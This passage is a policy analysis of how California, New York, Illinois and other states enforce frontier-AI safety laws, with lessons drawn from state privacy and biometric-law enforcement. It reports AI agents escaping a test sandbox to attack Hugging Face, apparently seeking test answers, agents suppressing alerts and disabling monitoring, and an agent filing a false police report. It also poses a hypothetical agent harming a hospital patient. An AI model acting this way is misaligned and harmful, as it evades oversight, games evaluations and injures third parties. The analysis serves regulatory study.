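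Bonta's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it has announced no case over the model. This silence could mean that the office found no violation, never looked, or is still looking. It also makes a second enforcer's job harder, because a New York official who wants to fill gaps in California's enforcement can't learn from newspapers that California has quietly dropped a case. The two offices can talk in private. They may then agree to divide the work, or each may assume that the other is handling it.

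### What California did about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

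California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

The suit relies on two general powers that are much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites these two laws and not SB 53. Bonta is seeking court orders to stop the practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of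 profits. He is not seeking SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million in this suit, and he has announced no other case seeking it.

SB 53 could still matter to the suit indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes, so a developer that violates SB 53 may also be violating the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Failing to comply would also breach SB 53 if any of those policies were in OpenAI's published framework, and misleading the public would if the claims concerned catastrophic risk.

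SB 53 doesn't cover the attack itself well. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report the loss of control. The category for deceptive models doesn't require an injury, so it might cover some of the company's other incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It is unclear whether that raised catastrophic risk enough to require a report. If New York's law had been in force in July, it probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report an attack on a New York company either.

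General consumer law had no such gap, and it also offered remedies that SB 53 lacks, since SB 53's penalty section provides for fines but not for an order to change how a company tests its models. Decades of judgments have also made consumer law predictable, so a lawyer choosing between the two would have had good reason to start with it.

The suit is evidence that p is high when an incident is this conspicuous. It also makes the worry that California would go easy on a home company, which was reasonable a year ago, seem weaker. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and gone to the FBI, and the press covered it for weeks, so the attorney general didn't need a reporting law to hear of it. A second enforcer adds little in such a case, but it adds more if the first has too few people to pursue every company. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singled the company out over a problem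 that every major laboratory has identified. If he is right, New York could pursue a developer that California has left alone.

California already has other enforcers. District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can bring Unfair Competition Law cases for penalties, and private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can ask a court for an injunction. In November, four advocacy groups sought an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over what they describe as a wave of autonomous attacks, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). None of these enforcers can claim SB 53's own penalties, but p should include the chance that any of them acts on the underlying conduct.

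California's frontier law did not make it easy for the state to get information. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta alleges that the company refused to describe the rest in detail and answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A second attorney general would be asking the same reluctant company, but two sets of demands might extract more than one, particularly if a judge in either state enforced them.

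### What Alabama and Montana could do without a frontier law

Attorneys general in states with no frontier law acted before California did. On 3 August, fifteen of them, all Republicans, wrote to Altman. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published and signed first, they told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and to protect staff who raised concerns. They also asked it to stop internal evaluations that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation" until the company could run them safely. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

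Alabama then went further when Attorney General Steve Marshall subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* dates the subpoena to 20 August, almost six weeks before the one Bonta announced.

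Montana did less. Its attorney general, Austin Knudsen, signed the August letter. Montana Public Radio's *Briefs* (2026) reported that in May he and nine other Republican attorneys general had asked federal regulators to look closely at OpenAI before it listed its shares. Knudsen has not announced a Montana investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The two groups of states therefore overlapped without a second frontier law. They were politically independent of each other, unlike California, New York and Illinois, but they did not have independent information. Marshall's office drew on a Reuters report and OpenAI's blog post for the wording of several requests, and six of the sixteen requests repeat the August letter almost word for word.

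A frontier law would have improved Alabama's position in several ways, first by giving Marshall a specific duty to enforce. Under a deceptive practices law, he has to show that a test that went wrong in a laboratory amounts to deceiving or mistreating consumers. Under a copy of SB 53, he could instead show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, and he wouldn't need to find an Alabamian whom the breach harmed. The Next Web observes that none of the sixteen requests mentions Alabama's consumers or residents, which gives OpenAI an obvious argument that the state is overreaching. A company that failed to send Alabama a required filing would plainly have done something wrong in Alabama.

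The state would also have been receiving summaries of OpenAI's assessments of internal-use risk every few months, so it would have had them before it needed them and could have compared them with what happened in July. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so Marshall could have asked for specific papers. Instead he had to ask for everything about every policy on evaluation safety, with no date limit. California's experience suggests caution about the value of these summaries, because they contain only what the company chose to assess.

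Staff would have been safer, too. Marshall has asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. He is presumably looking for witnesses, but an engineer might reasonably hesitate to raise the next concern. Under a whistleblower section like California's, such people could approach the state themselves, and the state would not need to ask their employer who they are.

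Finally, a frontier law would have made the penalty clearer. Marshall's subpoena specifies no penalty, and what OpenAI would owe under a general consumer law depends on how a court counts deceptive acts. A copy of SB 53 would have set a maximum of $1 million per violation, though that may be less than OpenAI would owe under the consumer law.

Some of this help reaches Alabama without any action by its legislature. Once California requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, any state's attorney general can argue that breaking a promise in the framework deceived the public. The Federal Trade Commission built much of its privacy enforcement on this reasoning, treating a company's breach of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice. The argument is harder to make for safety frameworks because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's thresholds for biological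 risk, and a court may decide that a broken promise nobody relied on did not deceive anyone. Still, the first law produces public promises that other states can try to enforce under their existing powers, so a second law would add less protection.

Federal officials are also part of the baseline. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports in the autumn that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

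### Whether two fines deter more than one

A second enforcer can add protection by adding a second fine, even when the first has already acted. If each acts on 30 per cent of violations and wins $1 million each time, a developer that breaks the rule expects to pay $300,000 under one law and $600,000 under two, however much the two enforcers' cases overlap. None of the three statutes requires a state to deduct what another has collected, although a judge or a settling attorney general might do so. In biometric privacy, Meta paid Texas after settling with users in Illinois over the same face-recognition feature.

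The problem is that the fines are small relative to developers' revenue. Anthropic took in about $7.7 million an hour in the third quarter of 2026, based on the $17 billion in quarterly revenue reported in a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time for Anthropic to earn it, at third-quarter rates |
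|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| A first violation, fined in all three states | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| A later violation, fined in all three states | $7 million | 55 minutes |
| A later violation under New York's original bill | $30 million | 3 hours 54 minutes |

A purely calculating company would compare the fine with what it gains from breaking the rule. Suppose skipping a promised test lets a developer release a model a week early, and this is worth 1 per cent of that week's revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $13 million. Even if all three states caught the violation and imposed the maximum fine, the company would still gain about $10 million on a first offence. Extra enforcers can't make the fine a deterrent when the largest possible fine is smaller than the gain.

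The second fine makes a difference for smaller companies with annual revenue between roughly $1.6 billion and $3.1 billion. On the same assumptions, these companies gain between $300,000 and $600,000 from the early release, so an expected fine of $300,000 under one law doesn't deter them, but two such fines do. A developer with $500 million a year in revenue gains only about $96,000, so one law is already enough to deter it. The revenue range moves if any of the assumptions change, but the companies with the most capable models are likely to be well above it.

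The maximum applies to each violation, but SB 53 does not define how to count them. A court might treat a framework that a company ignored for six months as one violation or as many. High counts have produced large penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, where 400 violations at $2,500 each equal one maximum fine under SB 53. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after an appeal in 2022, although the penalty for each deceptive communication was only $1,250. If Bonta persuades a court to count OpenAI's safety claims in a similar way, the older law could cost the company far more than SB 53 would, and New York's higher ceiling for later violations would be minor by comparison.

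Companies also have reasons besides the fine to avoid a lawsuit. A court can order a company to change how it tests its models. The case may force it to hand over internal messages, which can then reach the press. Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed to go public, and companies that sell shares have to tell investors about serious litigation. A second suit over the same events would repeat most of these effects, but they would be weaker because the documents would be ready and the press would have already covered the story. If California had not sued, a New York suit would have the full effect.

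The European Commission, whose rules already bind many of these developers, can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone would be $510 million, more than seventy times what California, New York and Illinois could together collect for a single later violation.

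## How state privacy laws spread and who enforced them

No state has announced a case for penalties under a frontier AI law, so any estimate of how likely a second attorney general is to act where the first has not is still a guess. Privacy law does have an enforcement record. States copied one another's privacy statutes in two waves, first for biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans and later for personal data in general, but they differed on who could sue.

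### Three biometric laws

Illinois passed the first state law on biometric data in 2008. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get their written consent. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 and Washington in 2017. Bloomberg Law's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Statute* (2017) compared the three and called Illinois's law the most protective of consumers and Washington's arguably the friendliest to business.

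| State and year | Who can sue | Amount | Face scans | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Anyone whose rights under the law a company violates | $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if higher | Covered | Few suits before 2015, thousands since |
| Texas, 2009 | Attorney general only | Up to $25,000 per violation | Covered | No suit until 2022, then settlements with Meta and Google |
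| Washington, 2017 | Attorney general only | Penalties under the state's Consumer Protection Act | Probably not covered | No publicly known case |

Illinois's biometric privacy law gave people the right to sue, but *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) describes litigation under it as largely dormant until 2015. The paper counts 909 federal cases between January 2015 and September 2024, with yearly filings rising from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. It links the jump mainly to a January 2019 ruling by the Illinois Supreme Court. A mother had sued the amusement park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's fingerprints for a season pass, and the court held that she did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. The paper's count leaves out cases that stayed in state court. Legal Dive, using figures from NPR, puts the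 total at more than 2,000 suits since 2018.

The best-known case began in 2015, when Facebook users in Illinois sued over the company's face scans. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. Almost 1.6 million people claimed shares of at least $345 each.

Texas had a law against the same conduct, but its attorney general did not enforce it for almost 13 years. ZwillGen's *Don't Mess With Texas* (2024) contrasts this with the many class actions in Illinois. In February 2022, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over Tag Suggestions, a feature that had run face recognition on users' photos since 2011. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years. The Texas Attorney General called this the largest settlement any single state had won, and the first under the biometric law. The suit also included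 claims under the state's general law against deceptive trade practices.

Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas almost the same amount, $1.375 billion, and the state announced the signed agreement that October. The money settled two suits from 2022, only one of which concerned biometric data (Bracewell, 2025). That suit accused Google of collecting voiceprints and face geometry through Google Photos, Google Assistant and the Nest Hub Max, a home display. The other was brought under the deceptive practices law and concerned location tracking and the Incognito browsing mode.

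Washington's attorney general has no publicly known case under the 2017 law, perhaps because the law forbids so little. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.375 RCW Biometric Identifiers*, a company has to give notice, get consent or offer an opt-out only if it stores biometric data for a "commercial purpose", which means selling or disclosing the data to others so that they can market unrelated goods. A shop that scans faces to catch shoplifters falls outside the law. Oberly and Brenner, in *Beyond BIPA*, add that the text never mentions face geometry, so it seems to leave out facial recognition. The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Data Privacy Hub*, a web page on the state's privacy laws, covers its health data law and data breaches but not the biometric law.

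### What the unused laws achieved

A law can affect what companies do even if nobody has enforced it. In January 2018 Google released a phone feature that matched a user's selfie with a face in a painting, but left out users in Illinois and Texas, almost certainly because of those states' biometric laws. Nobody had enforced the Texas law yet, but a possible penalty of $25,000 per face was a large risk for a minor feature. The same risk did not stop Facebook, which scanned Texans' faces for a decade.

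Private plaintiffs had already done much of the enforcement by the time Texas acted. Paxton sued Meta a year after the Illinois settlement won approval. By then Facebook had announced that it would shut down its face recognition system everywhere and delete the templates of more than a billion people. Illinois users also reached a $100 million settlement with Google over Google Photos well before Texas settled with the company. *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes a Google spokesman as saying that the Texas deal settled "old claims" about policies the company had long since changed.

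Texas therefore did not catch violations that everyone else had missed, which is the gain from a second enforcer that (1 − p) × q measures. It did penalize Meta for harm to Texans, whom the Illinois settlement did not pay, and it raised the feature's total cost to Meta from $650 million to just over $2 billion. The higher total gives other companies more reason not to scan faces without consent.

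The three biometric laws differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who may sue, but those of Illinois and Texas can be fairly compared because both cover face scans. Texas has more than twice as many people as Illinois, but its attorney general is known to have brought two biometric suits by the end of 2025, while people in Illinois had brought thousands.

The right to sue was not enough by itself, as Illinois's first seven years show. Washington had a similar experience after passing the My Health My Data Act in 2023. The act covers health information, including biometric data, that federal health privacy rules miss, and it lets residents sue. Lawyers predicted many cases, but LexBlog reported the first class action in February 2025, almost a year after the act took effect. A plaintiff in Washington has to sue under the Consumer Protection Act and show an injury to business or property.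 In Illinois, a plaintiff doesn't have to show an injury and can claim a fixed sum, so a lawyer can combine thousands of small claims into a case worth bringing.

Fixed sums can also add up to disproportionate claims. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, that every scan was a separate violation. A worker who clocked in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year could have claimed $500,000 a year, even at the lower rate for negligence. In 2024 the legislature limited this to one violation per person, which cuts the same claim to $1,000. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending.

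Many of the defendants were employers with fingerprint time clocks. Of the federal cases that Fensom and colleagues studied, 52 per cent involved fingerprints and 44 per cent were against manufacturers or retailers. No attorney general would have gone after most of these companies. Supporters of private suits can see that as a success, and business groups as proof that lawyers chase easy money.

Illinois users received cheques, whereas The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Paxton's office did not say where Meta's $1.4 billion would go.

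### A lighter template for personal data

Comprehensive privacy laws cover nearly every kind of personal data. They typically let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them and opt out of its sale. California passed the first in 2018, but most states that followed copied a bill that never passed in the state where it originated.

According to GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*, Reuven Carlyle, then a state senator, introduced the Washington Privacy Act in 2019. It passed the Senate by 46 votes to 1 and died in the House. A year later both chambers passed a bill but could not agree on a final version. The Senate wanted to leave enforcement to the attorney general, and the House wanted consumers to be able to sue as well. In March 2021 Virginia passed a law closely modelled on Carlyle's bill, and that law became the template for others.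 MultiState notes that the laws in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island, which took effect in January 2026, largely mirror Virginia's.

The number of states with privacy laws rose from 20 to 24 in the first half of 2026, after a year without any new laws (Salow, 2026, *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States*). The four new laws take effect in January 2027 in Louisiana and Oklahoma, May 2027 in Alabama and January 2028 in Vermont, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Some lists have only 23 states because they leave out Florida, whose law is narrower than the rest.

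Of the 20 state privacy laws on the books at the start of 2026, only California's lets individuals sue, and only over certain data breaches. The four new laws largely follow the same framework as the others.

Solove (2026) points out in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that all these laws reach companies in other states. But each law protects only its own state's residents, so even a close copy gives new protection to the residents of the state that passes it. In January, Oklahomans will gain a legal right to make a data company delete their records.

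### Few cases, and more joint work

California has brought the most cases. It is the only state with a separate privacy agency, which voters created in 2020, and its attorney general also enforces the law. The attorney general's first settlement was with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, for $1.2 million in 2022. In 2025 the health website Healthline paid the attorney general $1.55 million, and Honda paid the agency $632,500. The retailer Tractor Supply then paid $1.35 million, the agency's largest settlement up to that point, according to Secure Privacy's *US State Privacy Law Tracker (2026)*.

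Other states have announced few cases. Connecticut settled with a ticket website for $85,000 in 2025. In January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate over location data collected from drivers' phones, the first lawsuit by an attorney general under a comprehensive privacy law. Virginia, whose law many states copied, seems to have announced no cases under it by the end of 2025.

Secure Privacy estimates that fines and penalties against American companies came to $1.4 billion in 2025. Google's settlement with Texas would account for nearly all of that, and it relied on two older laws.

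The template these laws share partly explains the lack of visible enforcement. Many of them began with a right to cure, which lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation in time, often within 30 days. An attorney general may have sent dozens of letters that got violations fixed but were never made public. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *2026 Privacy Compliance Uplifts and Enforcement Risks* observes that regulators have often pursued violations they could spot without a subpoena, such as a website whose opt-out button does nothing.

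State enforcers have worked together more formally since 2025. That April, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators to share expertise and coordinate investigations. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined later that year. In September, California, Colorado and Connecticut wrote jointly to businesses that seemed to be ignoring the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell a visitor's data. Loyola University Chicago's *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement* describes a general shift from passing laws to enforcing them.

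Attorneys general have cooperated for much longer under general consumer law, which doesn't require states to have matching privacy statutes. In 2022, a coalition of 40 states settled with Google over location tracking for $391 million, an average of less than $10 million each. Texas sued alone and settled for more than three times the coalition's total, although its settlement covered more claims. A small state with few lawyers would still do better in the coalition, because it could hardly have afforded the case that Texas brought with the help of private law firms.

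Cooperation has a mixed effect on what a second law adds. One state's technical expert can serve several others, so offices that could not have built a case on their own may be able to join one. But a misunderstanding of how the browser signal works would have led all three states that sent the letters to make the same mistake.

### Whether light laws became stronger

Critics say the template spread because industry wanted it to. Microsoft endorsed the Senate's version of the Washington bill, and some lawmakers and consumer groups complained that technology lobbyists had rewritten it. In November 2021 Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the bill that became Virginia's law, after raising its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. GeekWire traces the Virginia text to Carlyle's bill, so Amazon presumably based its draft on that bill.

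In early 2025 two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and US PIRG, graded 19 state privacy laws. Nearly half got an F and none got an A. The grades reflect the groups' own preferences, including strict limits on what companies may collect and a right to sue, so any law based on the template was bound to score badly. The grades are still meaningful for readers who think those features matter.

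Supporters of the template reply that a state can pass a light law first and strengthen it later. Carlyle told GeekWire that he wanted to establish basic consumer rights that states could revise. He blamed the failure in Washington on people who would accept nothing less than a "grand slam home run for individual lawsuits". Shelley Kloba, a state representative who has introduced a stricter bill every year since 2021, now seems partly persuaded. She may accept private suits for some violations and attorney general enforcement for the rest, because she has seen other states pass laws and then improve them.

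Several states have strengthened their privacy laws. Connecticut voted in 2025 to lower the threshold at which its privacy law covers a company from 100,000 consumers to 35,000, and passed further privacy legislation in 2026. In September 2026 Delaware banned companies from selling sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer requested, as MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reported. The advertising industry opposed the change and EPIC praised it. *Beyond GDPR* (2026) finds that some of Illinois's biometric data requirements on disclosure, purpose and retention now appear in comprehensive laws such as Colorado's, though without letting individuals sue, as Illinois does.

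An existing privacy law also makes new rules easier to write. Carlyle's bill included a right to opt out of automated profiling in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, years before most legislators had thought about AI. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), told GeekWire that the states with laws on automated decisions had built them on top of their privacy laws.

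The improvements have limits. California's governor vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data in 2026, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon listed 11 states that still had a right to cure at the start of 2026. That right was due to end by July in only three of them, and Virginia was not one of the three. Most importantly, no state had amended its comprehensive law by the end of 2025 to give individuals a general right to sue. The record therefore supports Carlyle on what companies may do with data, at least in the states that kept working on their laws, but not on who can enforce the rules.

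Holding out for the right to sue has also left people in Washington with no general right to see or delete their data, seven years after Carlyle's bill. The state's attorney general called for a comprehensive law in August 2026, but WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026) notes that he took no side in his report on the dispute over private suits that has blocked such a law.

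### What carries over to frontier AI laws

None of the three frontier laws lets the public sue for damages, so they resemble the biometric laws of Texas and Washington, which produced no public case in their first nine years.

A wait that long seems unlikely for frontier AI, because attorneys general are already paying attention. Bonta sued OpenAI within a year of SB 53 taking effect, though under older laws. The Texas record is more worrying for less visible violations. Paxton sued Meta after private plaintiffs had uncovered the facts and shown that the company would pay, and private plaintiffs cannot do that under a frontier law. Lily Li, a lawyer who spoke to IAPP, expects consumers to use SB 53 disclosures as evidence in suits under deceptive-practices laws. But they would have to show that they lost something, and customers rarely lose anything when a developer skips a test.

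The large sums do not carry over to SB 53 either. One violation for each of a million Texans would have exposed Meta to $25 billion in penalties, which made a $1.4 billion settlement look reasonable. SB 53's penalty does not multiply by the number of people at risk, so a court would have to find 1,400 violations to reach $1.4 billion. Texas also brought in two private law firms to help with the Meta case. Firms that work for a share of the winnings would have little reason to sue OpenAI for a share of $1 million.

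A second state may also have trouble suing a Californian company in its own courts. In January 2025 a Texas appeals court threw out the state's location suit against Google. *Texas Reaches $1.375B Settlement with Google in Data Privacy Suits* (Casady, 2025) reported that the judges did not consider Texas to be Google's home and thought the state's claims too weakly connected to Google's conduct there. Texas asked its Supreme Court to review the ruling, warning that Allstate and the manufacturer 3M were already citing it in their own cases. Google settled before the court decided whether to hear the appeal, so the jurisdiction question remains open in Texas.

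New York could face the same argument if it sues a San Francisco developer for ignoring the developer's own framework. A case over a missing incident report would be easier, because the report was due in New York. The filing duties that make a near copy of another state's law look like extra paperwork may be the parts a second attorney general can most easily enforce. Officials can also see without a subpoena that a developer has published no framework, or has released a model without a transparency report. If frontier AI regulators act as privacy regulators have, their first cases will be about missing documents.

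The argument for starting with a light law is stronger for frontier AI than for privacy. When Delaware restricted the sale of sensitive data, only people in Delaware gained a legal right. A company-wide duty can protect people in every state, so a single determined legislature can improve on the first frontier AI law for the whole country. The danger is that legislators elsewhere treat that first law as the most a state should ask for. One of Lapowsky's sources feared this in New York, where a law that "was always meant to be a floor" would become a ceiling.

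The three frontier states could set up a group modeled on the Consortium of Privacy Regulators before New York and Illinois begin receiving reports in January. They would need no new law to discuss published frameworks or share an expert. Sharing confidential material would be harder, since California's rules on sharing incident reports seem to leave out other states. The privacy consortium includes Indiana, whose attorney general is a Republican, and a frontier group could get a similar political mix by inviting Alabama and the other states that have questioned OpenAI.

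## Stricter terms in the second law

A missing document is easy to prove, but a second state gains more when its law requires a document that the first state's law doesn't. New York and Illinois added only a few pages to California's text. Both added clauses on incident deadlines, ownership and fees. New York also added clauses on rulemaking, and Illinois added clauses on audits.

### What New York requires beyond California's text

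California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. But California's SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how" a developer "approaches" ten topics, while the amended New York statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. Illinois kept California's wording. A single vague paragraph on protecting model weights might satisfy California but fall short in New York, where failing to publish a compliant document is a violation. No court has yet had to decide whether the difference in wording matters.

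New York also changed who controls the timetable for summaries of internal-use risk. Both states set a default of every three months. California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule by telling the state, but in New York the office has to agree before a developer can switch to, say, annual reports.

The New York Act adds a disclosure statement, which a large developer must file with the office before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the developer's business names, its addresses and three contacts who will answer official questions. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. For a public company the threshold is 50 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to go public, so their lists may soon be very short. The Act expressly keeps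 only the contact details out of the office's public list of filers, which suggests that the office may publish the owners too.

Ownership disclosures could reveal a foreign investor or a rival's stake, but they do little to make a model safer. The contacts are probably more useful, because officials with an urgent question will know whom to call. The filing rule is also worded like a licence, since a company may not operate without a current statement. The daily fine for ignoring it is trivial for a company of this size. However, an older New York statute lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking state law, so a developer that refused to file might risk a court order as well as the fine.

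Large developers must also pay the running costs of the office in "pro rata shares". The Act doesn't say whether that means equal shares or shares based on revenue. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, as much as the largest fine for a first violation. The fee pays for New York's staff without relying on the legislature to find money each year, though it doesn't change how a company handles risk. California's law has no equivalent. Companies can't withhold the money if they dislike the office's work.

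### One incident under three deadlines

Suppose a San Francisco developer's AI agent leaves its test environment one Monday morning in 2027. The company also sells the underlying model in New York and Illinois. Ten hours after the first alert, a hospital in Ohio tells the company that the agent has changed the settings on its infusion pumps and that a patient has been harmed. A loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois.

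| Hours after the first alert | What has happened | Whom the developer must have told |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring shows the agent outside its test environment | Nobody, because there is no known injury |
| 10 | The hospital reports the injury | Nobody yet, but the clocks start |
| 34 | The agent may still be able to hurt patients | If so, an appropriate authority, under all three laws |
| 82 | The 72-hour deadlines expire | New York's office; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
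| 370 | California's 15-day deadline expires | California's Office of Emergency Services |

All three statutes use the same sentence for the 24-hour warning, so a single call to the police in Ohio could satisfy them all. None of the three state offices has to be notified by hour 34.

The reports due at hour 82 are short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a brief description. Each state's reporting form must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but none of the laws requires one.

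Illinois has the most direct route to a prosecutor, because the developer must send the report to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency. In New York the report goes to the office within the Department of Financial Services, which must consider forwarding it to the attorney general. SB 53 does not name California's attorney general as a recipient, but it lets the attorney general pass reports on, which implies that he or she will have them. New York's office could also send its copy to California or Ohio. California's emergency officials might then learn of an incident at a California company 12 days before California law required the company to tell them.

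The clocks may not all start at hour 10. California's starts when the company discovers the incident. If engineers need until hour 60 to confirm that the agent caused the harm, the company can argue that it discovered the incident then, and that its deadline is hour 420. In Illinois the clock starts when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief, so waiting for confirmation doesn't delay the deadline. New York's Act refers to a determination "or" a reasonable belief. The natural reading is that whichever comes first starts the clock, but a company's lawyers could argue for the later one and report at hour 132.

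A company with 15 days to report an incident can finish most of its inquiry before it writes anything. With 72 hours, it needs engineers who already know when to call the lawyers, and somebody with the authority to decide that an event qualifies. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, therefore advises developers to check their incident protocols against New York's deadline. Officials will receive less accurate reports under the shorter deadline, but they can start asking questions while the logs are fresh and before the company has settled on its account.

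A faster deadline for reporting incidents adds little if a report is almost never required. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, and most of its categories require an injury. A 72-hour deadline would therefore probably have produced no reports about OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control during testing.

### The audit in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Section 10 requires the company to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risk, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't cover it directly. But the framework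 must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor must check whether the company did what it said.

The Illinois statute restricts who may audit a developer. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. However, a developer can choose a different auditor the next year, so an auditor that hopes to keep the contract has some reason to be lenient, as do the accounting firms that audit public companies.

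The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking or copying. A developer could use these restrictions to make an audit harder than it needs to be. The audit report must describe the methods used and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell if the auditor saw very little.

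That report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in an investigation.

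An auditor would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because outsiders could not see OpenAI's autonomy tests or the reasoning of its internal Safety Advisory Group. An auditor with access to both would have had to say in a signed report whether the company had followed its framework. Even if the auditor had agreed with OpenAI, someone outside the company would have checked. But the report could have come many months after the release, because the Act requires a yearly audit rather than one for each model. The Act also sets no date for the first report, so the public may not see one until late 2028 or 2029.

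Enforcers in other states can use the audit report because it goes on a public website. If an auditor finds that a company ignored its framework, the company has probably broken California's and New York's laws too. A published audit therefore makes both enforcers more likely to act, while a verbatim copy of the first law raises that chance only for the second. In the earlier invented example, there was a 0.37 chance that at least one of two enforcers facing the same obstacles would act. If audits raised California's chance from 0.30 to 0.45, the combined chance would be 0.505.

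The audit checks whether a company kept its own promises, so a company that promised little can pass easily. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description is fair, but the company still decides what the auditor verifies. New York's demand for detail could help, since an auditor can check a detailed promise more easily than a vague one.

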